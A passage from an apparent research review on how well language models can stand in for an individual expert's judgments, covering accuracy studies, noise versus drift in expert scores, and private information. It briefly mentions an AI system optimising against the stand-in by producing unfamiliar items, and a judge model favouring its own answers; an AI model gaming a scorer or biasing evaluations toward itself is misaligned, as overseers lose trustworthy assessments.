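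| Expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuning | Model editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% |
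| **Average** | **16.1%** | **27.1%** | **33.3%** | **29.4%** |

The scales have four or five levels, so random guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time. Without examples, the model did worse than that for all but two experts, and for expert E no method clearly beat guessing. Some of the errors reflect the experts' own inconsistency, since they changed many of their scores when they rated proposals again three months later. But inconsistency can't explain results below chance, which suggest that the model was systematically too generous or too strict, or used only part of the scale.

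No method was best for every expert. Fine-tuning had the highest average and beat editing by 26 points for expert D. Editing did better for five experts, but by less than two points for four of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing can make small corrections when an expert's scores are already close to the model's, and that a more unusual expert needs fine-tuning.

Both the choice and the number of examples mattered. Editing with a single scored proposal raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on the proposal, and the same proposal could help with one expert and do little for another. Average accuracy peaked at 25.4% after six edits, and further edits brought no consistent improvement.

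Accuracy varied even more between dimensions than between experts. Averaged over experts and numbers of edits, it was 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for need validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that the text of a proposal contains most of what is needed to judge the first three, while the other three require knowledge of the market or a judgment about values.

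The explanation is plausible for specificity, which is about how clearly the text describes a product, but less so for market size. Few proposals contain enough to show how many companies would buy the product, and Lin and colleagues elsewhere list market size among the dimensions that often require outside knowledge. Missing information alone also can't explain accuracies of 4% and 6%, because random guessing would do much better.

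PBIG-DATA suggests that how hard a dimension is depends partly on the model and the method. Need validity was one of the worst dimensions for LLaMA, but it was the one on which GPT-5 mini matched experts best when it had their own scores. A funder should test each dimension separately rather than assume that those that were hard in one study will be hard for its own stand-in.

### When the expert breaks with the majority

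Language models generally agree more closely with the majority of human coders than with individual coders, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). This is partly because a majority vote contains less noise than one person's label. How well a model can stand in for one expert depends on whether the expert's own examples can teach it to depart from the majority where the expert does.

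*PERSONAJUDGE* is the most direct test. Its 32 annotators made 4,200 judgments, half about which of two replies was more helpful and half about which was more harmless. Three people judged each pair. For each annotator, He and colleagues drew examples from 40 judgments and tested the model on another 60. They tried all 64 combinations of four models, four numbers of examples and four kinds of information about the annotator's judgments.

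Averaged over all set-ups, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The headline gain of 9.9 points on harmlessness, from 48.2% to 58.1%, came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's spoken reasons, a set-up that gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. With so many set-ups, some will do well by luck. After He and colleagues corrected for this, only three of the 64 differences from the model without examples remained statistically significant on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

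At least some of the benefit was specific to the annotator. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher on harmlessness and 4.4 points higher on helpfulness with examples from the target annotator than with examples from other annotators. On harmlessness, this advantage grew from zero with one example to about four points with eight.

Annotators disagreed with the majority on 20% of the harmlessness items and 23% of the helpfulness items. On those items, the stand-ins matched the annotator's answer exactly 36.7% and 36.0% of the time, respectively. This is barely better than the 33.3% expected from picking among the three answers at random, though a model that always gave the majority's answer would get none right.

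Two other results are more encouraging. When a stand-in departed from the majority on a deviation item, it chose the annotator's answer over the remaining one 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stand-ins also departed from the majority 12 to 15 percentage points more often when the annotator did.

The same figures also give a funder little reason to rely on a dissent by such a stand-in. On harmlessness, they imply that the stand-ins disagreed with the majority on about 59% of the items where the annotator also disagreed with it, but also on about 48% of the items where the annotator agreed with it. Since annotators agreed with the majority four times in five, roughly three quarters of the stand-ins' dissents were on items where the annotator had not dissented. Only about 15% of the dissents on harmlessness matched what the annotator had said, compared with about 18%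 on helpfulness.

A baseline that always gave the annotator's most frequent answer would have been about two points more accurate than the average stand-in on harmlessness and four points less accurate on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically reliable. The recommended set-up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored eight to nine points above this baseline, but He and colleagues picked it from the 64 after seeing the results, so a funder would need to confirm the advantage on new items.

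Accuracy varied widely between annotators, from 39% to 66% on helpfulness when averaged over all set-ups. Two habits made people harder to simulate:

- **Choosing neutral often.** On helpfulness, the correlation between an annotator's rate of neutral answers and the stand-in's accuracy was −.89. It was only −.27 on harmlessness.
- **Disagreeing with the other annotators.** The correlation with accuracy was −.68 on helpfulness and −.46 on harmlessness, and the link remained after He and colleagues allowed for neutral answers.

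Ten annotators did both tasks. Those who often chose neutral on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of .73), but those who were easy to simulate on one were not reliably easy to simulate on the other. A funder therefore can't assume that a model that predicts an expert's scores well on one kind of proposal will predict them well on another. The experts who disagree most with their colleagues give a funder the most reason to build a stand-in, but they are likely to be the hardest to simulate.

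### Asking experts to explain their standards

Two of the studies above also gave the model people's own explanations, and got opposite results.

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, adding the annotators' spoken reasons to the examples raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically reliable. Adding logs of clicks, scrolling and mouse movements lowered accuracy to 45.7% on harmlessness and 49.2% on helpfulness. Combining the logs with the reasons also made the reasons less useful. *PERSONAJUDGE* put the logs into the prompt as a list of events, and suggests that summaries, such as how often an annotator reread a reply, might work better. Collecting the logs took annotators no extra time, whereas giving reasons took about five minutes per item, roughly five times as long as the judgment.

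Lin and colleagues added the experts' stated criteria for each dimension to the information used in model editing. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, rose for one and stayed the same for the other. It fell by 3.2 points on average, and by 13.3 points for expert G's stand-in. When the researchers also added the experts' explanations of a few scores, the average loss grew to 5.1 points compared with background information alone.

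| | He and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people explained | Each judgment used as an example | General criteria, then a few example scores |
| How they did it | Aloud, while watching a replay of their own session | In a questionnaire after the original scoring |
| How the model received it | In the prompt, next to the judgment it explained | Through changes to the model's weights |
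| Models | Four large models from 2024 and 2025 | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| Effect on accuracy | Up by 1.6 and 3.6 points | Down by 3.2 and 5.1 points |

One likely cause is that a reason given for a specific case records what the person noticed there, while a general rule leaves out the exceptions. An expert may write that she rewards technical feasibility and still give high scores to daring ideas that might not work. The replay probably also helped annotators remember what they had considered. But specificity can't be the whole explanation, because explanations of specific scores made Lin's results worse. The editing method may matter more, since it is designed to insert compact facts, and a description of how somebody weighs six dimensions is not a compact fact. Neither study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so their separate effects are unknown.

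Stated criteria also rarely include a rule for which takes priority when they conflict. An expert may write that she looks for sound methods and original ideas without saying which matters more to her when a proposal has only one of them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which one answer beats another by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under a different set. If a rubric lists criteria without weights, the model has to supply its own.

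Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same six attributes. One listed them in a rubric, and the other learned a weight for each from labelled examples. The learned weights predicted more accurately than the rubric for three of four models and almost as accurately for the fourth. A funder could use the expert's stated criteria to decide which features to include, and her scores to estimate each one's weight. Dawes gave experts a similar role in linear models.

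Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, come closer to a controlled comparison of descriptions and examples. They modelled annotators who had judged pairs of sentences and explained each judgment. In one of the two tasks, four people labelled each pair by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small language model, gave the same label as the annotator it was modelling on this task.

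| What the model had | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a code for the annotator | 47.2% |
| A written profile of the annotator | 49.2% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% |
| The profile and 50 examples | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotator's labels and explanations | 63.8% |

A profile summarising the annotator's past judgments and explanations was a poor substitute for examples, but adding one to the examples helped a little. Building profiles this way avoided the problem of people misdescribing themselves, but the profiles still left out much of what the examples contained.

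The researchers then tried to make the fine-tuned models more distinctive. They took two annotators who had given the same label for different reasons, and trained the model to prefer the target annotator's explanation. For example, one annotator reasoned that calling a man "a bad lot" doesn't show he is dishonest, because bad people can be honest. The ordinary fine-tuned model left this out and wrote that he might also be a good person. After the extra training, the model wrote that a bad person can be honest or dishonest.

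The extra training made the explanations easier to recognise as the target annotator's, but label accuracy fell from 63.8% to 62.7%. So a stand-in can get better at imitating an expert's explanations without getting better at predicting the expert's decisions. A funder who reads a few convincing explanations in the expert's style could easily trust the scores too much.

A single explanation also contains little evidence of who wrote it. A classifier picked the right annotator out of four 57% of the time from one explanation and 96% from 50 explanations together. So someone checking whether a stand-in has learned an expert's way of reasoning should look at dozens of cases together.

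### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are small, old or both, and current models may make better use of an expert's examples. In PBIG-DATA, the advantage of the expert's own scores over other people's grew with model size. Chen, Hong and colleagues also prompted two much larger models, with 70 billion and 235 billion parameters. These came closer to the fine-tuned small models, especially in predicting labels, but were not consistently better at imitating individual annotators.

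A more capable model isn't necessarily closer to experts' standards. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and three 2026 models compared the same answers from clinical AI tools. Without examples of the specialists' judgments, the models generally agreed with them about which tool was best, but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was .47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, .27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −.20 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. The models therefore start some way from expert opinion, but because the comparison concerns the specialists as a group, it doesn't show how far one expert's examples would move the models.

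*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests how well 54 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, infer the unstated preferences of 42 real users. But the models work from traces of the users' daily lives, which are very different from a set of scored proposals.

### Building an expert from published writing

A funder that has none of the expert's scores might try to build a stand-in from her articles and talks. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that does this for public figures. Given a name, the tool searches for the person's essays, papers, talks and interviews, extracts ideas and quotations, and checks the quotations against the sources. It then writes a file on how the person thinks, which an AI agent can load before starting a task.

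Kassis tested files on four experts with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5. The comparisons included the same agent with no file, with a one-line instruction to act as the expert, and with a profile a model wrote from memory. The results differ according to what the file is expected to provide.

**Knowledge of the expert's views.** With the file, the agent correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, while no version without access to the sources got more than 10 right. A high score was expected because Kassis had written the questions from the same sources as the files. A keyword search of those sources got 15 to 17 right. The file also prevented the agent from attributing the wrong position to the expert, an error that agents with the one-line instruction or the profile from memory made in one to four of the 20 answers. The agent without any persona never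 made this error either.

When the agent answered short, open questions, other language models could usually tell which of the four experts it was imitating. The profile from memory worked at least as well as the sourced file. Recognition fell by about 20 percentage points when Kassis attached background material to the same questions. On engineering tasks, recognition was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

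The tests of how well the agent reproduced the expert's judgment were too easy to show whether the file helped. On the engineering tasks, every version of the agent found 94% to 97% of the planted problems. On 16 new scenarios that called for the experts' principles, every version scored between 94% and 100%. The agent already gave the recommended answer without knowing anything about the expert, so the file could improve little.

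Asking language models whether an answer sounds like the expert doesn't solve this problem, because even models that agreed would be judging the voice. Models can also disagree. Of four that judged the same pairs of answers, two preferred those based on a stereotype of the expert, and two showed no clear preference.

Published writing also covers only what the expert chose to make public. A grant reviewer's articles may explain her theories in detail but not why she gives one competent proposal a 3 and another a 4. Kassis suggests testing future files on decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's usual answer, and using raters who know the expert's work. These decisions resemble deviation items, except that the expert differs from the model's default rather than from most colleagues.

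## Changes in the expert's judgment over time

A stand-in learns nothing about the expert after its last label. If the funder trains one on scores that end in December, the stand-in can at best score next autumn's proposals as she would have in December.

Suppose she gave last year's proposals an average of 3.0 and gives this year's an average of 3.4. Part of the rise could be occasion noise, if she read this year's on better days. Part could also be drift, if she has become more generous or no longer minds something she used to mark down. Or the proposals may have changed, perhaps because applicants now write better ones. An AI system trained to get high scores from the stand-in can also cause this kind of change, by producing items unlike any she has scored. Only drift makes her old scores misleading about her present standards, although new kinds of proposals can also expose gaps in what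 the stand-in has learned.

To find out how much of the 0.4 rise in the expert's average score comes from the proposals, the funder can ask her to rescore some of last year's. If those now average 0.1 higher than before, about 0.3 of the rise comes from the new proposals. The remaining 0.1 could be either noise or drift in her judgment.

### A re-rating after three months

Lin and colleagues had experts rescore a set of business proposals about three months after the original scoring. Of the scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The researchers read this as drift and conclude that a stand-in for such experts has to match judgments that change over time. They also suggest that drift helps explain why the experts' written criteria, which were produced after the original scoring, did not improve the researchers' models.

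The figures are weak evidence for this. The average change is only +0.125 points (.375 − .25), and noise alone can produce a similar pattern. The expert from an earlier example, who gives a proposal a 3 half the time, a 2 a quarter of the time and a 4 a quarter of the time, also repeats her score 37.5% of the time, even though her standards never change. Her score rises by one point 25% of the time, falls by one point 25% of the time, and moves by two points the remaining 12.5%.

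Whether noise could explain the result depends largely on how many scores the experts repeated, which Lin and colleagues don't report. The percentages fit as few as eight: three unchanged, two lower and three higher. In a sample of eight, the noisy expert would show no two-point changes about a third of the time, so noise would be a good explanation.

The same percentages would be real evidence of drift if they came from 80 independent scores. No score moved by two points, so if noise can't move a score by more than one point, each proposal has only two possible scores, and at most half of the scores should change on average. With 80 scores, chance would produce changes in 62.5% or more only about 2% of the time. Even then, 30 rises against 20 falls could easily be luck. Experts would mostly be revising some proposals upwards and others downwards, rather than becoming more generous overall.

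### Telling noise from drift

A better design has the expert rescore one set of proposals after a few days and another after several months. Noise affects both sets, but drift has had time to affect only the second:

mean squared change after days = 2 × noise variance

mean squared change after months = 2 × noise variance + drift

Drift here means the average squared size of the lasting changes in the expert's scores. It can be estimated by subtracting the mean squared change after a few days from the mean squared change after three months. If half of her scores move by one point after a few days, the first figure is .50. The pattern in Lin's study would give .625 after three months, so the estimated drift is .125. The average rise of 0.125 points accounts for only .125² = .016 of that drift. The other .109 comes from changes that differ between proposals, as would happen if she had come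 to care more about method and less about novelty. If her scores moved as much after a few days as after three months, the estimate of drift would be zero.

With 50 proposals in each set, the margin of error on the .125 would be about .19, and the funder would need to rescore roughly 120 in each set to distinguish it from zero. A change in strictness is easier to detect, since rescoring 50 proposals after some months would be enough to find a general shift of about a quarter of a point.

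If the expert remembers her earlier scores in the few-days set, the noise will look smaller than it is and the drift larger. Mixing unmarked repeats in with new proposals reduces this risk. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats with two annotators who labelled whether they found certain phrasing in research papers annoying. One kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, and the second changed only two to "annoying" and none from it, so neither showed reliable drift.

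But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on papers from 2026 jumped from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. The annotator labelled the two batches on different days, and the rate was flat within each. A jump like this may be drift, or it may be a mood that affected a whole batch. The funder should spread the rescoring over several days, because otherwise one unusual day could look like a lasting change.

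The choice of which proposals to rescore can also make the expert's judgment appear to drift. If her test-retest correlation is .70, a proposal she scored 2 points above her average will, on average, score only 1.4 points above it the second time, because part of the first score was random error. A funder who asked her to rescore only her favourites would wrongly conclude that she had become stricter.

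Something similar may have happened in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (.678) than with their own first scores, which suggests that both annotators had moved to a new, shared standard. However, the researchers seem to have picked the texts by how far the annotators had first disagreed, which was more than 50 points for some texts. The first scores of such texts are probably noisier than usual, so rescoring would have brought the annotators closer together even if neither had changed their standards.

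### What repeated judgments show

Film ratings are fairly stable over a few years, even when noise and drift are counted together. Chen and colleagues found 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member had rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. On a ten-step scale, 49% of the second ratings matched the first, and the correlation between the two was .86. That correlation partly reflects differences in leniency between members, so it would probably be lower for a single person.

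Noise alone can still affect which model looks best. In *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017), participants rated the same film trailers in five separate trials. Their ratings fluctuated around a central value, and this changed the ranking of three recommender systems, so that one system could come out best or worst depending on which trial was used to test it. A funder who compares an old stand-in with an updated one on a single set of the expert's scores could therefore pick the worse one.

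An expert's judgment can also change through the work of judging. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for techniques of social influence before and after a long labelling job. Annotators' average agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was .442 (.514 for experts and .394 for the others). Agreement between experts rose slightly, from .383 to .405, while agreement between non-experts did not improve. According to the study, perfect agreement with earlier labels would mean that nobody had learned anything. If an expert has improved, a model trained on her early scores reproduces her less skilled judgment.

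Some changes in an expert's labels follow a pattern, so counting each one as a separate error can make the expert look more erratic than they are. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task months later. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both readings followed much the same sequence of roles, but the sequences were offset by one step. The study covered only one reader and three texts.

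### Rater drift in exam marking

Exam organisations have reason to look for drift, since a student's mark shouldn't depend on the year of the exam. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, define rater drift as a change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. Calibration, a form of quality control for raters, is one way to limit it.

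To detect drift, organisations use trend scoring, in which today's raters rescore a sample of answers from an earlier exam. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe samples that contain equal numbers of answers from each score level, match the original distribution of scores, or combine the two approaches. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that the usual analysis, which compares average scores or counts exact matches, often assumes the wrong sampling model. If the organisation picks a fixed number of answers at each original score, the original scores are not a random sample, and the analysis has to allow for that.

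The drift organisations find can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics marking was relatively stable and that marking of short English answers became slightly stricter. Essay marking became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on tests whose scales covered 432 to 582 points.

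This is reassuring about exams but is weaker evidence about a grant reviewer. Exam raters work under much tighter control. Programmes train them on rubrics and example answers, certify them, and monitor their work (Palermo, 2022). Trend scoring also compares groups of raters, often not the same people in both years, and one person's drift can cancel another's. A reviewer who works alone with a one-page rubric has nothing to correct her if she drifts from last year's standard.

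### Standards that change through grading

An expert's standards can change within an afternoon. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the changes that grading leads people to make to their criteria. They watched people grade a language model's outputs to build automatic checks that matched their grades. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade but have to grade to discover their criteria.

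The expert's first 30 scores may follow different rules from her last 30, even if she gave them all in the same week. A model trained on both sets will learn a mixture of the rules.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, particularly about formatting and readability. But it raises the possibility that this was a response to the particular outputs people saw rather than genuine drift. Someone who has just read ten badly formatted answers will naturally mention formatting, but may not care about it in the next batch.

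After the expert adds a criterion, she can rescore some of her earliest items, mixed with new ones from a different source, to test whether her standards have changed or she was only reacting to one batch. If they have changed, she should apply the new criterion to both sets of items. Otherwise, the criterion should have little effect on her scores for either set.

Later tools are designed with criteria drift in mind. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring rules from examples so that people don't have to write down all their criteria in advance. It compares what items with the same score have in common and what separates them from items with other scores. This helps an expert discover her rules, but those rules can still go out of date. A simpler precaution is to treat the first few dozen scores as practice and have the expert revisit them before anyone trains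 a model.

### What old data are still worth

In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a person's past writing helps a language model predict their later writing. They gave the model part of a person's past writing and measured its cross-entropy on that person's later texts, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the actual words. One dataset contained product reviews and the other research paper abstracts.

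| History given to the model | Product reviews | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent texts | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier portion | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| The person's oldest texts | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Another person's texts | 2.539 | 2.058 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |

For reviews, the oldest texts kept about half of the advantage that the most recent texts had over a stranger's texts. For abstracts, the oldest texts kept only 7% of that advantage and were slightly worse than no history.

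These results measure text rather than scores. A researcher who changes topics uses different words, so an old abstract becomes a poor guide to the next one even if the researcher's standards haven't changed. Of the three explanations at the start of this section, a change in the items may account for much of the decline. The film ratings suggest that scores can remain a useful guide for much longer. The funder can check this directly by training one stand-in on the expert's oldest 50 scores and another on 50 more recent ones, then testing both on her newest scores.

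### How models handle changed preferences

A language model given the expert's whole history, with dates, might be able to work out for itself what has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations with an assistant. Sometimes a life event changes what a user wants. For example, a user who liked philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The model then has to choose the reply that fits the user's current preference from five options. These can include a reply that fits the old preference.

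The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. So outdated preferences were a consistent problem but not the main reason for the low scores.

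Newer models often fail to infer a changed preference even when they have the evidence for it. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy from 27% to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 69% for Gemini 4 Argon. When three human annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority chose the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

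To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers treat this as the rate at which events change preferences, but as in Lin's study, some of the change must be noise. They recorded which events participants had delayed or cancelled, and left those out of the estimate. Ratings from before and after cancelled events would make a useful comparison, because the events can't have caused any change in them.

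*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds test users from social media activity. It treats an isolated contradiction as noise, but a repeated pattern can count as a change. A lasting preference needs at least 20 explicit signals, such as likes, or many more implicit ones. That works for users with more than 4,000 recorded events in a month, but an expert who scores 50 proposals a year might take years to give 20 signals about one criterion.

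### Keeping a stand-in up to date

**Recency weighting** gives newer scores more influence in training. With a half-life of one year, a score from a year ago counts half as much as one from today, and one from two years ago counts a quarter as much. This takes none of the expert's time, but it makes the data noisier. If she gave her 200 scores evenly over four years, a one-year half-life leaves the equivalent of about 127 equally weighted scores, and a six-month half-life about 72. The funder would give up a lot of information about her personal match to correct for drift that may be small.

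It is often better to forget selectively. If the expert has become stricter but likes the same things, the funder can keep what the model learned about her preferences and re-estimate only her leniency. About 25 new scores are enough for a usable estimate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applies the same idea to a system that chooses between chatbot replies for each user. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, the method lowers its confidence only in the features of that reply.

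In tests that changed some users' preferences partway through, this method did 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that stopped learning did worse than choosing replies at random. But the changes were artificial and large enough to stand out from noise, and the system received a rating after every choice. When an expert scores only a few proposals a month, a surprising score is more likely to come from a bad day.

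In **scheduled re-labelling**, the expert scores some new proposals at regular intervals and the funder retrains the model. The main drawback is the time this takes her, although the scores also serve as real reviews. Updating the model very often may add little. In *WASP*, a version updated only when its predictions had clearly worsened went through about a third as many updates as one updated after every batch, and kept 94% of the improvement on one measure of text similarity. The funder can also use her latest scores to check how well the current model predicts them, but a drop in accuracy could come from drift or from unfamiliar proposals.

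To separate those two causes, the funder can use **anchor items**, which are old items that the expert scores again at intervals, as in trend scoring. Because the items themselves stay the same, a change in her scores can't come from new kinds of proposals. The funder should choose them at random from her past scores, hide them among new proposals, and replace some each time so that she doesn't memorize them. If her scores vary as much as in Lin's study, 20 anchors will be enough to detect a general shift of about a third of a point, but not a subtle change in priorities.

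The drawback is that the expert spends time on proposals the funder has already decided. If each takes 5 to 15 minutes, as with the philosophical critiques described earlier, a round of 20 anchors would take 1 hour 40 minutes to 5 hours. But the second scores are also useful for training. In research on recommender systems, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) found that asking people to rate old items again, and using the repeat ratings to reduce noise, made predictions significantly more accurate.

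When an anchor's score moves, the funder can also ask the expert whether she knows why. If she can't tell, that suggests the change is noise. If she says, for example, that she no longer marks down small pilot studies, the funder can add that sentence to the stand-in's prompt and check whether the stand-in predicts her next scores better. The *HorizonBench* results suggest that stating a change can help a great deal, but the benchmark didn't test predictions of an expert's scores, and experts' descriptions of their own standards have a mixed record.

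## What the absent expert knows about a new case

Even an up-to-date stand-in can lack a single fact that would change the expert's score for a proposal. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who collected the patient data that Goldberg used, gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for past cases to show how much weight to give them.

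Suppose the expert knows that a collaborator essential to a proposal has just left the field. She would give the proposal a 2, while the stand-in, which has only the text, gives it a 4. Another thousand of her past scores wouldn't prevent this, because the missing fact is about the proposal rather than about her. Researchers use the term "private information" for anything relevant that the person knows and the model lacks.

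Her past scores reflect private information too. If she knew things about some of the 200 proposals that weren't in the files, their effect on her scores can't be distinguished from noise using the files alone. But she would probably remember those things when rescoring, so their effect is included in the stable judgment measured by her test-retest correlation. Suppose that correlation is .70, and that private information accounts for 10% of the variance in her scores. The highest correlation with her scores that a stand-in could reach from the files alone is then √.60 = .77, instead of √.70 = .84.

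This limit on fidelity applies even if her information is worthless. A false rumour about an applicant makes the score she gives as hard to predict as a true one would. The C term of the lens model partly captures whether her information helps predict how projects turn out.

### Seeing too many broken legs

Meehl also warned that people see such exceptions too often. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg decides the outcome. A feeling that an applicant sounded evasive is much harder to check, and it may have nothing to do with the outcome.

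Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. Five of its 20 errors are broken legs, and the expert spots all five. She also sees exceptions in 15 of the other 95 cases, but chooses those no better than chance, so the formula was right in about 13 of them. Overriding all 20 predictions therefore corrects seven errors and adds 13, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 74%. Her overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

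People also tend to assume they are better at this than most. Grove and Meehl (1996) imagine 20 studies in which only one or two of 100 clinicians beat the formula. They ask what, other than pride, would entitle a clinician who has kept no record of past predictions to claim to be one of those few.

### Film-goers who forecast their own ratings

The MovieLens study by Chen and colleagues provides the most direct measurement of what a person's record leaves out. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a particular film. Those who hadn't could forecast the rating they would give it. For 551 of these forecasts, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

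The researchers compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three recommenders trained on up to 33 million ratings. The recommenders also used everything the member had rated before making the forecast, typically 471 ratings, more than twice the funder's 200 scores. One recommender used inferred tastes, another used the member's ratings of similar films, and a third combined all the predictions with facts such as the film's genre and age.

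| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Correlation beyond the averages | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own forecast | .69 | .63 | 72% |
| Combined model | .59 | .47 | 66% |
| Similar films | .56 | .41 | 67% |
| Inferred tastes | .54 | .39 | 64% |
| The site's own prediction | .34 | .11 | 56% |

The middle column shows the correlation after Chen and colleagues subtracted the rating predicted from the member's and the film's averages. The remainder is mostly personal match and noise, so members knew something about how well a film suited them that hundreds of their ratings hadn't revealed.

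Adding a member's forecast to all the information the recommenders had cut the squared error by 26%, but the combination did not reliably improve on the forecast alone.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a few forecasts from each member could reveal general tastes that the recommenders had missed, so that the site could then stop asking. They used the forecasts each member had already made about other films, typically 11. Summaries of these forecasts didn't reliably improve the predictions, even when they gave more weight to similar films. The member's forecast about the film in question still cut the error by about a fifth. The summaries were fairly simple, and a better model might reuse more of what members had said.

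Members might also have remembered their forecasts and rated the films to match. To check this, the researchers used 238 cases in which a member said they hadn't seen a film they had already rated, typically about four years earlier. The forecasts can't have influenced those old ratings, but still correlated .67 with them.

On these films, however, the machines did as well as the members or better, with correlations of .69 to .73. The films were older and had about twice as many ratings as those in the main sample, and the members had rated far more films. In the main sample, the members' lead over the inferred-tastes model tended to be larger where there was less data. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, the correlations were .65 for members and .41 for the model.

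The members' advantage is also less certain for ranking. They put two of their own films in the right order somewhat more often than the trained recommenders did, but only 77 members had given different ratings to at least two films, and the gap could be due to chance. So a funder who only wants to rank proposals can't assume that asking the expert would beat a good model of her.

Only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts were usable, mostly because members never rated the film. They were much more likely to rate films they expected to enjoy, and did so after 10.2% of five-star forecasts and 0.6% of one-star forecasts. The members' lead remained when Chen and colleagues reweighted the 551 cases to resemble the rest, but reweighting can't correct for differences that the site didn't record.

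The film-goers also weren't experts, and they were forecasting their own enjoyment, which they know unusually well. The recommenders knew a film's genre and age but not its plot or cast, and some of what the film-goers knew may have been ordinary information like this. A language model can read the whole proposal, so an expert's forecast might add less to its predictions, though the study didn't test language models.

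### When an expert's information outweighs the noise

Studies of experts mostly test whether an expert improves predictions of an outcome, such as sales or a patient's health, rather than predictions of the score the expert would give. Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, propose that whether people or models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it.

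Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers with simple statistical models in five business forecasting situations. Combining the two beat either alone every time. On average, the combination explained .09 more of the variance than the better of the two alone, a 16% increase. They also examined a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally.

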